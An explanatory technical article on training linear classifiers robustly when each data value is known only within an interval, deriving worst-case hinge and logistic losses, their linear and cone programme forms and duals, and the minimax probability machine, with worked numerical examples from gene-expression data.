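# Robust classification when training data are known only to within intervals

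## What does it mean to train a classifier on intervals instead of exact values?

Robust classification with interval data is a way to train a classifier, a rule that sorts objects into two classes, when each training measurement is known only to lie between a lower and an upper bound. The aim is to find the classifier that does best on the least favourable data set within those bounds. El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis proposed the method in a 2003 technical report from the University of California, Berkeley, *Robust Classification with Interval Data*. It belongs to robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics for finding decisions that remain acceptable whatever values the uncertain numbers take.

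In a patent application, *Apparatus and method for classifying multi-dimensional biological data*, El Ghaoui and Natsoulis (2007) used data on gene expression, the degree to which each gene in a tissue is active. Researchers had dosed rats with a compound, three animals to a group, and then measured the activity of their genes. The data covered 8,565 genes and 194 compounds, with three measurements for each compound. One task was to distinguish fibrates, a family of drugs for high blood lipids, from all the other compounds by gene activity alone.

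Three measurements of the same gene rarely agree. Suppose that for one compound the measurements are 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4 for gene 1 (as logarithms of the ratio to a baseline level) and −0.5, −0.4 and −0.3 for gene 2. The means are 1.1 and −0.4, and the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.1. A conventional method trains on only the two means, so it loses the fact that gene 1's standard deviation is three times gene 2's. The interval method keeps both a typical value and a spread for each gene and compound.

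### Margin and loss

A linear classifier has a weight for each feature (here, each gene), collected in a vector w, and a constant b. It computes

wᵀx + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

for a point x and assigns the class by the sign of the result. Each training point carries a label y, which is +1 for compounds in the class of interest and −1 for the rest. The margin is m = y(wᵀx + b), which is positive when the classifier puts the point on the side of its label. With w = (2, −1) and b = −2, the averaged compound (1.1, −0.4) scores 2.2 + 0.4 − 2 = 0.6. Its margin is 0.6 if its label is +1, and −0.6 if its label is −1.

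Training chooses w and b to make a total loss over the training points small. The hinge loss of a point is

max(0, 1 − m).

It is the loss of the support vector machine, a standard method that looks for a boundary with room to spare on both sides. A margin of 0.6 costs 0.4: the point is on the right side, but too close to the boundary to be free. With the opposite label the same compound costs 1.6. A point on the wrong side always costs more than 1, so the summed hinge loss is never smaller than the number of training errors. (El Ghaoui and Natsoulis describe the sum as the number of errors itself, which is a little loose.)

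The logistic loss is

log(1 + e⁻ᵐ),

with the natural logarithm. It comes from a model in which a point has its label with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. At a margin of 0.6 the probability is about 0.65 and the loss 0.44; at −0.6 the loss is 1.04. Unlike the hinge loss it never reaches zero, so even a comfortably classified point keeps a small pull on the weights.

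### The interval matrix model

Put the typical values into a matrix X with one row per gene and one column per compound. Put the half-widths of the intervals, half the distance from lower to upper bound, into a matrix Σ of the same shape. A single number ρ ≥ 0, the scale, multiplies all the half-widths at once. The data sets to guard against are then all matrices Z in

𝒳(ρ) = { Z : X − ρΣ ≤ Z ≤ X + ρΣ },

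where the inequalities hold entry by entry. This is the interval matrix model, and 𝒳(ρ) is its uncertainty set. Santosa (2005), in *Learning from Data with Uncertainty*, a dissertation with a short summary of the Berkeley report, describes ρ as a global measure of uncertainty. At ρ = 0 the data are exact. If the standard deviations serve as half-widths, then at ρ = 1 the example compound can lie anywhere from 0.8 to 1.4 on gene 1 and from −0.5 to −0.3 on gene 2, and at ρ = 2 both ranges double.

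With two genes plotted, each compound sits at the center of a rectangle that is longer in the direction of the noisier gene. With more genes, the rectangle becomes a hyperrectangle, or box, and each compound's box has its own shape. Together, the boxes for the rat data form a single box with 8,565 × 194 dimensions, or about 1.66 million.

The training problem is

min over (w, b) of max over Z in 𝒳(ρ) of Σᵢ ℓ( yᵢ(wᵀzᵢ + b) ),

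where zᵢ is the i-th column of Z, ℓ is the hinge or the logistic loss, and the Σᵢ is an ordinary sum over the training points. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss of the classifier (w, b).

The minimum is outside the maximum because whoever trains the classifier must choose one w and one b before learning the true Z. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009), the standard textbook, calls such choices "here and now" decisions. If the order were reversed, each Z would get its own best classifier, and nobody would know which one to use.

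Committing to a classifier first also gives a guarantee. If the smallest achievable worst-case loss is 12, the chosen classifier has a loss of at most 12 on the true training data, wherever in the boxes they lie. The guarantee does not hold if the data lie outside the boxes, and Ben-Tal and colleagues make that limit an explicit assumption of the whole approach. It also does not cover compounds that were not in the training set.

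The example compound, with label +1, shows how the choice of classifier can change. The point (0.8, −0.3) lies in its box at ρ = 1, and there the classifier above scores 1.6 + 0.3 − 2 = −0.1. That is the wrong side, with a hinge loss of 1.1, the worst in the box. Now take w = (0, −4) and b = −1.1, which ignores gene 1 and leans on the steadier gene 2. At the averages this second classifier is slightly worse, with a loss of 0.5 against 0.4. But its margin never falls below 0.1 anywhere in the box, so its loss never exceeds 0.9. Training on averages would favour the first classifier and interval training the second. (One point is only a toy, since a larger b would remove its loss altogether. With both classes in the training set, raising b helps one at the expense of the other.)

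Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, give further reasons for the min-max form. An image classifier should give the same answer when the image changes slightly, and spammers alter their messages to get past filters. Both reasons concern new points, though, and a box chosen for measurement error in the training data may not suit them.

### Where the intervals come from, and what they leave out

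Repeated measurements are only one source of intervals. *Experimental Uncertainty Estimation and Statistics for Data Having Interval Uncertainty* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2007) describes eight. An instrument with a stated tolerance may give 12.64 ± 0.03, or the interval from 12.61 to 12.67. Rounding also produces an interval, even if none is stated, so a bare 12.64 stands for anything between 12.635 and 12.645. If a laboratory fails to detect an impurity, it knows only that the concentration lies between zero and the detection limit. The usual practice, which most theorists deplore, is to record half the limit as the value. The interval model uses the same number as its centre but also keeps the width.

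For a missing value, Ferson and colleagues allow an interval that runs to infinity. This is harmless for some statistics, but it doesn't work when training a classifier on worst-case loss, because any nonzero weight on the feature would make that loss infinite. A missing value therefore needs a finite range, such as one based on the physical limits of the quantity.

Ferson and colleagues use an interval to mean that the value is certainly inside it, with nothing assumed about where. They don't treat every position as equally likely, since a uniform distribution would already be a claim about probability. The interval matrix model treats intervals the same way, because its worst-case loss depends only on the bounds. Intervals built from replicates are harder to interpret this way. A standard deviation measures spread but doesn't bound the value, so the choice of half-widths needs a separate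 justification.

The box also leaves out correlation. If two genes always rise and fall together, the box still contains combinations in which one is high and the other low. The model treats every label as exact, so it cannot represent uncertainty about a compound's class.

A probability distribution inside the box would carry more information than the box alone, but Ben-Tal and colleagues object that identifying a general distribution in many dimensions usually takes a wholly unrealistic number of observations. In the rat data, for example, a covariance matrix for 8,565 genes has about 37 million distinct entries, while three measurements of every gene supply 25,695 numbers per compound.

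Computing time also matters. In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) compared set-based and exact probabilistic versions of an investment problem with ten risky assets. They solved 600 set-based versions in a little under ten minutes, whereas eight instances of the exact probabilistic version took about 5.2 hours. The set they built from intervals, with a cap on the total deviation, typically gave cautious portfolios that did less well than the exact solution when the assumed distribution was right. But those portfolios were the least affected when the returns were perturbed by up to 2%. This is a single example from finance, but the same trade-off recurs with interval classifiers.

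### Convex problems, linear programmes and cone programmes

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A bowl has this shape, unlike an egg carton. A convex optimisation problem minimises a convex function over a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points. In such a problem, if no small step improves a solution, no large step does either. Santosa contrasts training support vector machines, which has this property, with training neural networks, which can get stuck in a local optimum.

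Both losses above are convex in w and b. The hinge loss, for instance, is the larger of two functions whose graphs are planes. The worst-case loss is the maximum of many convex functions, one for each Z, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. So however wide the intervals are, any local minimum of the worst-case loss is also a global minimum.

The problem can still be hard to compute, since the maximum runs over infinitely many matrices. Bertsimas and colleagues call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size, and they warn that the robust version of a tractable problem may not be tractable. Whether it is depends largely on the shape of the uncertainty set.

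Linear programmes and second-order cone programmes are two kinds of convex problem that come up often. A linear programme minimises a linear function under linear inequalities. Hinge-loss training on exact data can be written as one by giving each point an extra variable eᵢ and minimising e₁ + … + e_N subject to eᵢ ≥ 0 and eᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b). A second-order cone programme also allows constraints on Euclidean length, such as √(w₁² + w₂²) ≤ t. The points (w₁, w₂, t) that satisfy this constraint form a cone standing on its tip, hence the name.

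Reliable algorithms exist for both. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe date Dantzig's simplex algorithm, the first method for linear programmes, to 1947. Karmarkar introduced the first polynomial-time interior-point method for them in 1984, and from the late 1980s Nesterov and Nemirovski extended such methods to nonlinear convex problems. By 2003, anyone who could write a training problem in one of these forms could use existing software to solve it.

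### Origins, and another meaning of "robust"

Ben-Tal and colleagues trace robust linear programming to a 1973 paper by Soyster, which almost no one followed up for two decades. Researchers including Ben-Tal and Nemirovski and El Ghaoui's group took up the subject around 1997, partly because ordinary solutions can fail badly. In one linear programme from a public test library, with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints, errors of 0.1% in the coefficients of a single constraint could make the optimal solution violate it by 450% of its required value. Protecting against errors of that size worsened the objective by less than 1% on every problem in the library. Data errors do less harm in a training loss than in a hard constraint, so these figures alone don't justify robust classifiers.

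In an October 2002 workshop talk, *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*, El Ghaoui (2002) treated data points as "unknown-but-bounded". He showed that points in hypercubes lead to a linear programme and points in ellipsoids to a quadratic one. He also interpreted the ordinary support vector machine as a search for the largest spheres around the data points that a boundary can still separate. In these models, every point had an uncertainty region of the same shape. The 2003 Berkeley report gave each data point its own intervals, as Santosa's summary shows.

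Statisticians had long used "robust" differently, usually to mean insensitive to outliers, the few observations that lie far from the rest. Xu and colleagues distinguish robust statistics from robust optimisation by purpose: robust statistics analyses how a given estimator behaves when the statistical model is slightly wrong, while robust optimisation turns an algorithm into a different one that withstands a stated set of disturbances.

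Interval training protects only against errors that fit inside the intervals. Suppose a compound has label −1 and the averages of the earlier example, but a typing error turns its 1.1 on gene 1 into 11. Under the first classifier, its hinge loss rises from 1.6 to 21.4. An interval of ±0.3 around 11 does not contain the true value, and the worst case inside that interval raises the loss further, to 22 when only gene 1's interval is counted. A method from robust statistics would try to limit the influence of such a point, but interval training has no mechanism for that.

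## How is the worst point in a box found?

The hinge and logistic losses are convex functions of a point's position, so for any given classifier the loss is largest at some corner of the box. A box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, and for one compound in the rat data, with its 8,565 genes, that number has 2,579 digits. According to *Convex Optimization Lecture Notes* (2017), maximising a convex function over a set is usually hard, partly because the corners can be exponentially many. With a linear classifier, however, the worst corner can be found without searching through them.

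Take a point x with label y and half-widths σ, and move it to z = x + u, where each shift uⱼ lies between −ρσⱼ and ρσⱼ. The margin becomes

y(wᵀz + b) = y(wᵀx + b) + yw₁u₁ + … + ywₙuₙ.

No term contains more than one shift, so each feature can go to its own harmful end without regard to the others. That is the lower end if ywⱼ is positive and the upper end if it is negative, and either way the margin drops by ρσⱼ|wⱼ|. (If wⱼ is zero, the feature's value makes no difference.) Adding up the drops gives

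lowest margin = y(wᵀx + b) − ρσᵀ|w|,

where |w| is the vector of absolute weights. The subtracted term, ρσᵀ|w|, is the allowance: the most by which noise inside the box can lower the margin. For the compound at (1.1, −0.4), with half-widths (0.3, 0.1) and w = (2, −1), the allowance at ρ = 1 is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. It takes the margin from 0.6 to −0.1, the worst value found earlier.

The same reasoning works for other shapes, but the allowance is different. Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines*, treat points known to within a ball of radius ρ, where the margin can fall by up to ρ times the Euclidean length of w. The worst point in a ball lies straight towards the boundary, so it moves whenever w changes direction, whereas the worst corner of a box changes only when a weight changes sign.

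### From one margin to the total loss

If a loss never rises as the margin rises, it is largest where the margin is lowest. The worst hinge loss of a point is therefore

max(0, 1 − y(wᵀx + b) + ρσᵀ|w|),

and for the logistic loss one likewise puts the lowest margin in place of the ordinary one. The rule also covers the plain count of errors, which charges 1 for a negative margin and 0 otherwise. So the worst-case number of training errors is the number of points whose lowest margin is negative.

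The total is no harder. Each point has its own box, and the position of one point places no restriction on the rest, so all of them can sit at their worst corners at once. The maximum of the sum is then the sum of the maxima:

max over Z in 𝒳(ρ) of Σᵢ ℓ( yᵢ(wᵀzᵢ + b) ) = Σᵢ ℓ( yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b) − ρσᵢᵀ|w| ).

This equation is exact. For the rat data, computing its right-hand side takes about 1.66 million multiplications for the scores and the same number for the allowances, roughly twice the work of computing the ordinary loss.

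The formula also identifies the points whose hinge loss is zero everywhere in their boxes, which are those with a lowest margin of at least 1. Nguyen and colleagues build on the equivalent fact for balls. During training, their method detects points that are certain to end up clear of the margin on one side or the other, and uses this to shrink the problem without changing the solution.

### A worked example

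Suppose there is one positive point at (3, 1) and one negative point at (−3, −1). Both have half-widths (2, 0.2), and b = 0. Feature 1 has the larger gap between the classes, 6 versus 2, but it is ten times as noisy.

The ordinary maximum-margin classifier uses the shortest w that gives both points a margin of at least 1. In this example, w = (0.3, 0.1), which is parallel to the line joining the two points. At ρ = 1 its allowance is 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.62, so the lowest margin is 0.38. This occurs at the corner (1, 0.8) of the positive point's box and at the corner (−1, −0.8) of the negative point's box.

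Now let ρ grow. The allowance grows in proportion and uses up the whole margin when ρ = 1/0.62, or about 1.61. This is the breakdown factor, the multiple of the half-widths at which noise can first push a point across the boundary. For a point with a positive margin it equals

y(wᵀx + b) / σᵀ|w|.

The breakdown factor is the distance to the boundary when the length of a shift is its largest component, measured in half-widths. Unlike the margin, it stays the same when w and b are multiplied by the same positive constant. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) used a closed formula for projecting a point onto a plane under any norm (any consistent way of measuring length).

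The following table compares the ordinary classifier with two that use a single feature, all scaled to a margin of 1.

| Classifier w | Allowance at ρ = 1 | Lowest margin at ρ = 1 | Breakdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1), ordinary | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.61 |
| (0.333, 0), feature 1 only | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1), feature 2 only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 |

Because of the box's shape, feature 2 alone tolerates three times as much noise as the ordinary classifier, despite its smaller gap. In the lecture *Robust Optimization in Machine Learning*, El Ghaoui (2012) gave every feature of every point the same half-width. If both half-widths in the example were 1, the breakdown factor would be 3 for feature 1 alone, 2.5 for the ordinary classifier and 1 for feature 2 alone.

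Minimising the worst-case hinge loss at ρ = 1 would not necessarily select feature 2. All three classifiers still have positive lowest margins there, and multiplying w by a large enough factor raises any positive margin to 1, where the hinge loss is zero. For the ordinary classifier, a factor of about 2.63 is enough. At ρ = 2, the ordinary classifier's lowest margin is −0.24, which rescaling w cannot make positive, while feature 2 alone still has a lowest margin of 0.6.

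### Why the worst-case loss stays convex

The worst-case loss is convex because it is a maximum of convex functions. The closed form also allows a direct proof that shows where each assumption is used.

Write fᵢ(w, b) for minus the lowest margin of point i, so that

fᵢ(w, b) = −yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b) + ρσᵢᵀ|w|.

Take two classifiers, (w, b) and (w′, b′), and mix them with weights θ and 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The first part of fᵢ is linear, so its value at the mixture is the mixture of its values. For the second part, the triangle inequality gives

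|θwⱼ + (1 − θ)w′ⱼ| ≤ θ|wⱼ| + (1 − θ)|w′ⱼ|

for every feature j. Multiplying by ρσᵢⱼ preserves the inequality because half-widths are never negative. Hence fᵢ at the mixture is at most the mixture of the two values of fᵢ, which is what convexity means.

Each point's worst-case loss is φ(fᵢ), where φ(f) = ℓ(−f). For the hinge and logistic losses, φ is convex and never decreases. The loss at the mixed classifier is at most φ of the mixture of the two values of fᵢ, because φ never decreases, and this is at most the mixture of the two losses, because φ is convex. So each point's worst-case loss is convex in (w, b), and so is the sum of these losses.

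The proof also relies on the loss being convex, which the closed form does not require. For example, the ramp loss, a hinge loss with a ceiling, falls as the margin rises, so the formula for the lowest margin still gives its worst case. But the ceiling makes the loss non-convex, so training can stop at a local minimum.

A convex objective can have more than one best classifier. In the example at ρ = 1, many choices of w bring the worst-case hinge loss to zero. Nguyen and colleagues add half the squared length of w to the objective, which makes it strongly convex and leaves a single solution.

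### The largest scale at which the boxes can be separated

Instead of fixing ρ, one can ask how far all the boxes can grow before no linear classifier separates them. The problem is

maximise ρ over (ρ, w, b), subject to yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b) ≥ ρσᵢᵀ|w| for every i and w ≠ 0.

Without the condition w ≠ 0, the answer would be infinite, because w = 0 and b = 0 satisfy every constraint at any scale. The problem is not convex in this form because it multiplies two unknowns, ρ and |w|.

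If all points share the same half-widths σ, a change of scale removes the difficulty. Multiplying w and b by a constant changes nothing of substance, so one may require ρσᵀ|w| = 1. Making ρ large then amounts to making σᵀ|w| small:

minimise σᵀ|w| over (w, b), subject to yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the linear programme from El Ghaoui's 2002 talk. The largest scale is 1 divided by its minimum. In the example, the two constraints are 3w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 1 and 3w₁ + w₂ − b ≥ 1. Adding them cancels b, so 3w₁ + w₂ must be at least 1. A unit of margin adds 2/3 to the objective if it comes from feature 1 and 0.2 if it comes from feature 2. No mixture of the features does better than feature 2 alone, so the minimum is 0.2, at w = (0, 1) and b = 0, and the largest scale is 5. The largest spheres, which belong to the ordinary classifier, have a radius of √10, about 3.16.

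If the half-widths differ from point to point, as they do in the rat data, no single rescaling works for all the constraints. For a fixed ρ, one can still check whether some classifier satisfies yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b) ≥ 1 + ρσᵢᵀ|w| for every i. Replacing |wⱼ| with a new variable tⱼ, where tⱼ ≥ wⱼ and tⱼ ≥ −wⱼ, turns this into a linear programme. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially the same conversion for any linear constraint whose coefficients lie in a box. If separation fails at one ρ, it also fails at every larger one, so repeatedly halving the range of possible values finds the limit. Starting from the range 0 to 10, twenty linear programmes locate it to within 0.00001.

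In robust optimisation, such a limit is called the radius of robust feasibility. *The radius of robust feasibility of uncertain mathematical programs* (Goberna, Jeyakumar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a number x that must satisfy x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 2, where every coefficient may be off by up to α. As α grows, the permitted range for x shrinks, until only x = 1 is left at α = 1/2. That problem still has a solution at the limit itself, but the classification example does not if the lowest margin must be at least 1. A classifier that uses only feature 2 then needs a weight of 1/(1 − 0.2ρ), which is 5 at ρ = 4 and 50 at ρ = 4.9. At ρ = 5 the boxes touch, and no finite weight is large enough.

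Allowing a different classifier for each data set in the boxes would not raise the limit of ρ = 5. The documentation of Octave Forge's *verintlinineqs*, a routine for linear inequalities with interval coefficients, cites a 1994 theorem by Rohn and Kreslová that if every system within the intervals has a solution, then all of them have a common one. So if no single classifier strictly separates the boxes, they contain a data set that no linear classifier can strictly separate. At ρ = 5, one such data set has both points at (0, 0) with opposite labels.

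### What the short cut depends on

The derivation needed a linear score, a loss that never rises with the margin, and a separate box for each point. Without a linear score, the harmful end of one feature's interval can depend on the other features. If the score contains the product z₁z₂, for instance, the harmful direction for feature 1 depends on the sign of feature 2. Maximising a general quadratic function over the corners of a cube includes the max-cut problem, which is to divide a network into two groups so that the links between them have the greatest total weight. *Convex Optimization Lecture Notes* classes it as NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it and most researchers doubt one exists. Non-linear classifiers therefore usually have to rely on bounds or approximations.

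A loss that sometimes rises with the margin complicates the search less. The squared loss (1 − m)² is the same at margins of 1.62 and 0.38, so the worst point may be at the corner with the highest margin instead of the lowest. With a linear score and a convex loss, checking those two corners is enough.

The worst case for the sum can be harder to find when the points do not have separate boxes. Suppose a badly calibrated instrument multiplies each feature by an unknown factor, the same for all points. An error in one factor may lower some margins and raise others, and which end of its interval does more harm in total can depend on the other factors. Finding the worst case then requires a search over corners again. *Strong solvability of linear interval systems of inequalities with simple dependencies* (Hladík, 2014) extended the classical results on interval inequalities to one case of dependence,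 in which two blocks of coefficients must be equal. Some other forms of dependence still allow a closed form, which Xu and colleagues obtained for certain sets that limit the total disturbance across points.

Convexity also depends on taking the worst point in each box. If we ask instead whether at least one data set in the boxes can be separated, the allowance is added to the margin rather than subtracted, and convexity is lost. For example, with a single feature, a positive point at 0 with half-width 1, ρ = 1 and b = −1, the best margin is |w| − 1. This is nonnegative at w = 1 and w = −1 but negative at w = 0, halfway between them. Hladík, in *Separation of convex polyhedral sets with uncertain data*, proved that answering this question is NP-hard in general when points may lie on the separating boundary.

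## Which convex problems follow for the standard losses?

Once the inner maximum is eliminated, robust training minimises over w and b alone, and the loss determines the type of convex problem. El Ghaoui and Natsoulis derived versions for the hinge loss, the logistic loss and the minimax probability machine, which uses the mean and spread of each class instead of a sum of losses over the points.

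### The support vector machine

With the hinge loss, the problem is

minimise e₁ + … + e_N over (w, b, e), subject to yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − eᵢ + ρσᵢᵀ|w| and eᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

We can again remove the absolute values to get a linear programme, this time by writing w = p − q, where p and q have no negative entries, and replacing |w| with p + q. For example, a weight of −3 becomes p = 0 and q = 3. The pair p = 1 and q = 4 also gives −3, but then p + q = 5 overstates the allowance. Subtracting 1 from both p and q doesn't change the weight and makes every constraint easier to satisfy, so overstating the allowance never lowers the loss, and the minimum stays the same.

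For n features and N points, the linear programme has 2n + N + 1 variables and N constraints, not counting the sign conditions. The rat data give 17,325 variables and 194 constraints. If a linear programme with N constraints has an optimal solution, it has one with at most N nonzero variables, so some optimal classifier uses no more than 194 of the 8,565 genes. The simplex method returns such a solution, while an interior-point method may return an optimum that uses more genes.

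For a positive point, the constraint reads

pᵀ(x − ρσ) − qᵀ(x + ρσ) + b ≥ 1 − e,

which pairs positive weights with the lower ends of the intervals and negative weights with the upper ends. Angulo, Anguita and González (2007), in *Interval discriminant analysis using Support Vector Machines*, reached the same split through interval arithmetic, a set of rules for carrying lower and upper bounds through a calculation. They minimise the squared length of w and require a margin of at least 1 everywhere in every box, so theirs is a quadratic programme. They also compared its size with that of an older formulation, which treats each box as a general polyhedron. By their formulas, data of the rats' size would need 3.3 million variables in the older form and 17,130 in the new one.

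The example in the previous section had points (3, 1) and (−3, −1) with half-widths (2, 0.2). At ρ = 2, the constraint multiplies p₁ by 3 − 4 = −1 and q₁ by −(3 + 4) = −7. Both coefficients are negative, so a weight of either sign on feature 1 reduces the margin. The coefficient of p₂ is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the loss reaches zero at w = (0, 1.67).

El Ghaoui and Natsoulis also multiply each eᵢ by N divided by the size of the point's class, and the problem remains a linear programme. With 36 fibrates among 194 compounds, the weight is 5.4 for a fibrate and 1.2 for any other compound.

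Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme with the same optimal value and one variable for each constraint of the first. Here it is

maximise a₁ + … + a_N, subject to 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ 1, Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ = 0, and |Σᵢ aᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ| ≤ ρ Σᵢ aᵢσᵢⱼ for every feature j.

The aᵢ are weights on the training points. The last condition requires that, for each gene, the weighted totals of the two classes differ by no more than noise within the boxes could produce. In the two-point example, this condition becomes 2a ≤ 0.4ρa for feature 2. When ρ < 5, only a = 0 satisfies it, so the worst-case loss is zero. At ρ = 5, where the boxes touch, a can rise to 1 for both points and the loss jumps to 2.

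### Logistic regression as maximum entropy

The same split turns robust logistic regression into

minimise Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ((p − q)ᵀxᵢ + b) + ρσᵢᵀ(p + q))) over p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 and b.

This is ordinary logistic regression with two columns per gene and no negative weights. The column for pⱼ holds xᵢⱼ − ρyᵢσᵢⱼ and the column for qⱼ holds −(xᵢⱼ + ρyᵢσᵢⱼ). These columns depend on the labels, so they can be used only for training. To classify a new compound, one applies w = p − q to its measured values.

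The dual starts from an identity for the logistic loss:

log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) = max over 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 of H(a) − am, where H(a) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a).

H(a) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability a. It is zero when the outcome is certain and largest, at log 2, when a = 1/2. The difference H(a) − am is largest at a = 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. At a margin of m = 0.6, a is 0.35, H(a) is 0.65 and am is 0.21, so the difference is 0.44, which equals the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

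Putting the identity into the robust problem gives a minimum over (w, b) of a maximum over a. The expression is convex in (w, b) and concave in a, and a ranges over a bounded set, so the two operations can change places. Now fix a. The terms with b add up to −b Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ, which has no lower limit unless Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ = 0. The terms with wⱼ are

−wⱼ Σᵢ aᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ + ρ|wⱼ| Σᵢ aᵢσᵢⱼ,

and their minimum is zero if |Σᵢ aᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ| ≤ ρ Σᵢ aᵢσᵢⱼ and minus infinity otherwise. What remains is to maximise H(a₁) + … + H(a_N) under exactly the constraints of the support vector machine's dual. The two methods differ only in the objective: one adds up the aᵢ, the other their entropies.

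El Ghaoui and Natsoulis write the constraint with labels c of 1 and 0 and with λᵢ for the model's probability that point i belongs to the class of interest. Then yᵢaᵢ = cᵢ − λᵢ, and the condition becomes

|X(c − λ)| ≤ ρΣ|c − λ|,

entry by entry, where Σ is the matrix of half-widths. It is linear despite the bars on the right, because |cᵢ − λᵢ| is 1 − λᵢ for a fibrate and λᵢ for any other compound. At ρ = 0 the condition is Xc = Xλ. For each gene, the total over the actual fibrates must then equal the total that the predicted probabilities imply, a requirement known as moment matching. Among all predictions that meet it, logistic regression picks the least committed. With intervals the totals need to agree only approximately, which leaves room for still less committed predictions.

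### A single worst data set

The loosened constraint holds for given weights a if and only if some matrix Z in the box matches the moments exactly, meaning Σᵢ aᵢyᵢzᵢⱼ = 0 for every gene j. If each xᵢⱼ moves by uᵢⱼ, with |uᵢⱼ| ≤ ρσᵢⱼ, the sum Σᵢ aᵢyᵢuᵢⱼ can take any value between −ρ Σᵢ aᵢσᵢⱼ and +ρ Σᵢ aᵢσᵢⱼ. It can therefore cancel Σᵢ aᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ exactly when |Σᵢ aᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ| ≤ ρ Σᵢ aᵢσᵢⱼ.

So the robust dual searches over all data sets in the box, and for each of them over the weights that match its moments exactly. But the second search is the dual of ordinary logistic regression on that data set. Hence

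min over (w, b) of max over Z of the loss = max over Z of min over (w, b) of the loss.

The same argument works for the hinge loss. A classifier chosen before the true data are known can guarantee as low a loss as a classifier chosen after seeing the least favourable data. The theorem of Rohn and Kreslová in the previous section is the same kind of result for separating the boxes.

The equality is a little surprising, because the usual theorems for exchanging a minimum and a maximum require a function that is concave in the variable being maximised, and both losses are convex in the data. A change of variables gives the required concavity. In the dual, the shifts appear only in products vᵢⱼ = aᵢuᵢⱼ, which must satisfy |vᵢⱼ| ≤ ρaᵢσᵢⱼ. The pairs (a, v) satisfying this condition form a convex set, and the objective is concave on it.

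If the robust problem attains its minimum, the robust classifier is an ordinary logistic regression fitted to one worst-case data set. The minimum is not attained when a classifier can separate the boxes, because the logistic loss then approaches zero without reaching it. In the worst-case data set, each compound's value for a gene with nonzero weight lies at the end of its interval that gives the larger loss. Choosing the values for a gene with zero weight takes more care.

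In an example with eight compounds and one gene, every interval has half-width 1. Three positive compounds lie at 1 and one at −1, while three negative compounds lie at −1 and one at 1. Logistic regression that treats these values as exact gives w = log 3, about 1.10, and b = 0. At ρ = 0.2, the worst data set has the positive compounds at 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and −1.2, and the negative compounds at −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and 1.2. Ordinary logistic regression on this data set gives w ≈ 0.75, which is also the robust solution.

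At ρ = 0.8 the robust weight is zero, whereas ordinary regression on the original values gives 1.10. The worst data set moves each value by 0.5, which gives both classes a mean of zero, so ordinary regression on that data set also gives the gene zero weight. Moving every value by the full 0.8 would give the positive compounds the lower mean and make the fitted weight negative. El Ghaoui and Natsoulis's formula for the worst data set uses only the signs of the weights, so it does not determine how far to move the values of genes with zero weight.

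### The minimax probability machine

Both problems so far control the loss on the training points. In *Minimax Probability Machine*, Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues instead aim to control the probability of misclassifying future points. They assume nothing about the distribution of each class except that its mean and covariance matrix are known. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

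Let the positive class have mean μ₊ and covariance matrix Γ₊. The score wᵀx + b then has mean wᵀμ₊ + b and standard deviation s₊ = √(wᵀΓ₊w). If the mean score lies κ standard deviations on the right side of the boundary, the probability of a score on the wrong side is at most

1/(1 + κ²),

and no smaller bound holds for every distribution with those moments. At κ = 2 the bound is 20%. For a normal distribution the true figure would be 2.3%, but as Lanckriet and colleagues show, assuming normality leads to the same boundary and changes only the stated probability.

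The method makes the smaller of the two classes' κ as large as possible. At the best b the two are equal, and adding the two equations for the mean scores gives

κ = wᵀ(μ₊ − μ₋) / (s₊ + s₋).

Rescaling w does not change the problem, so one can fix wᵀ(μ₊ − μ₋) = 1 and minimise s₊ + s₋. This is a second-order cone programme because each standard deviation is a Euclidean length. If the minimum is φ, then κ = 1/φ and the bound on the error is φ²/(1 + φ²). In tests on five benchmark problems, the guaranteed accuracy was always below the accuracy on held-out data. With a linear boundary, the guaranteed accuracy was 84.4% for breast cancer and 31.2% for diabetes, while the held-out accuracy was 97.2% and 73.8%.

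For the interval version, write the variance as an average over the training points of the class, so that s₊² is the mean of (wᵀ(xᵢ − μ₊))². Noise inside the box can raise the distance |wᵀ(xᵢ − μ₊)| by at most the allowance. The worst-case standard deviation is therefore

s₊ = √( (1/N₊) Σᵢ ( |wᵀ(xᵢ − μ₊)| + ρσᵢᵀ|w| )² ),

with the sum over the N₊ positive points, and likewise for the negative class. To get a cone programme, split w as before and give each point a variable rᵢ that is at least ρσᵢᵀ(p + q) plus wᵀ(xᵢ − μ) and also at least ρσᵢᵀ(p + q) minus it, where μ is the mean of the point's class. Then minimise the sum of the lengths of the two vectors r₊ and r₋, divided by √N₊ and √N₋.

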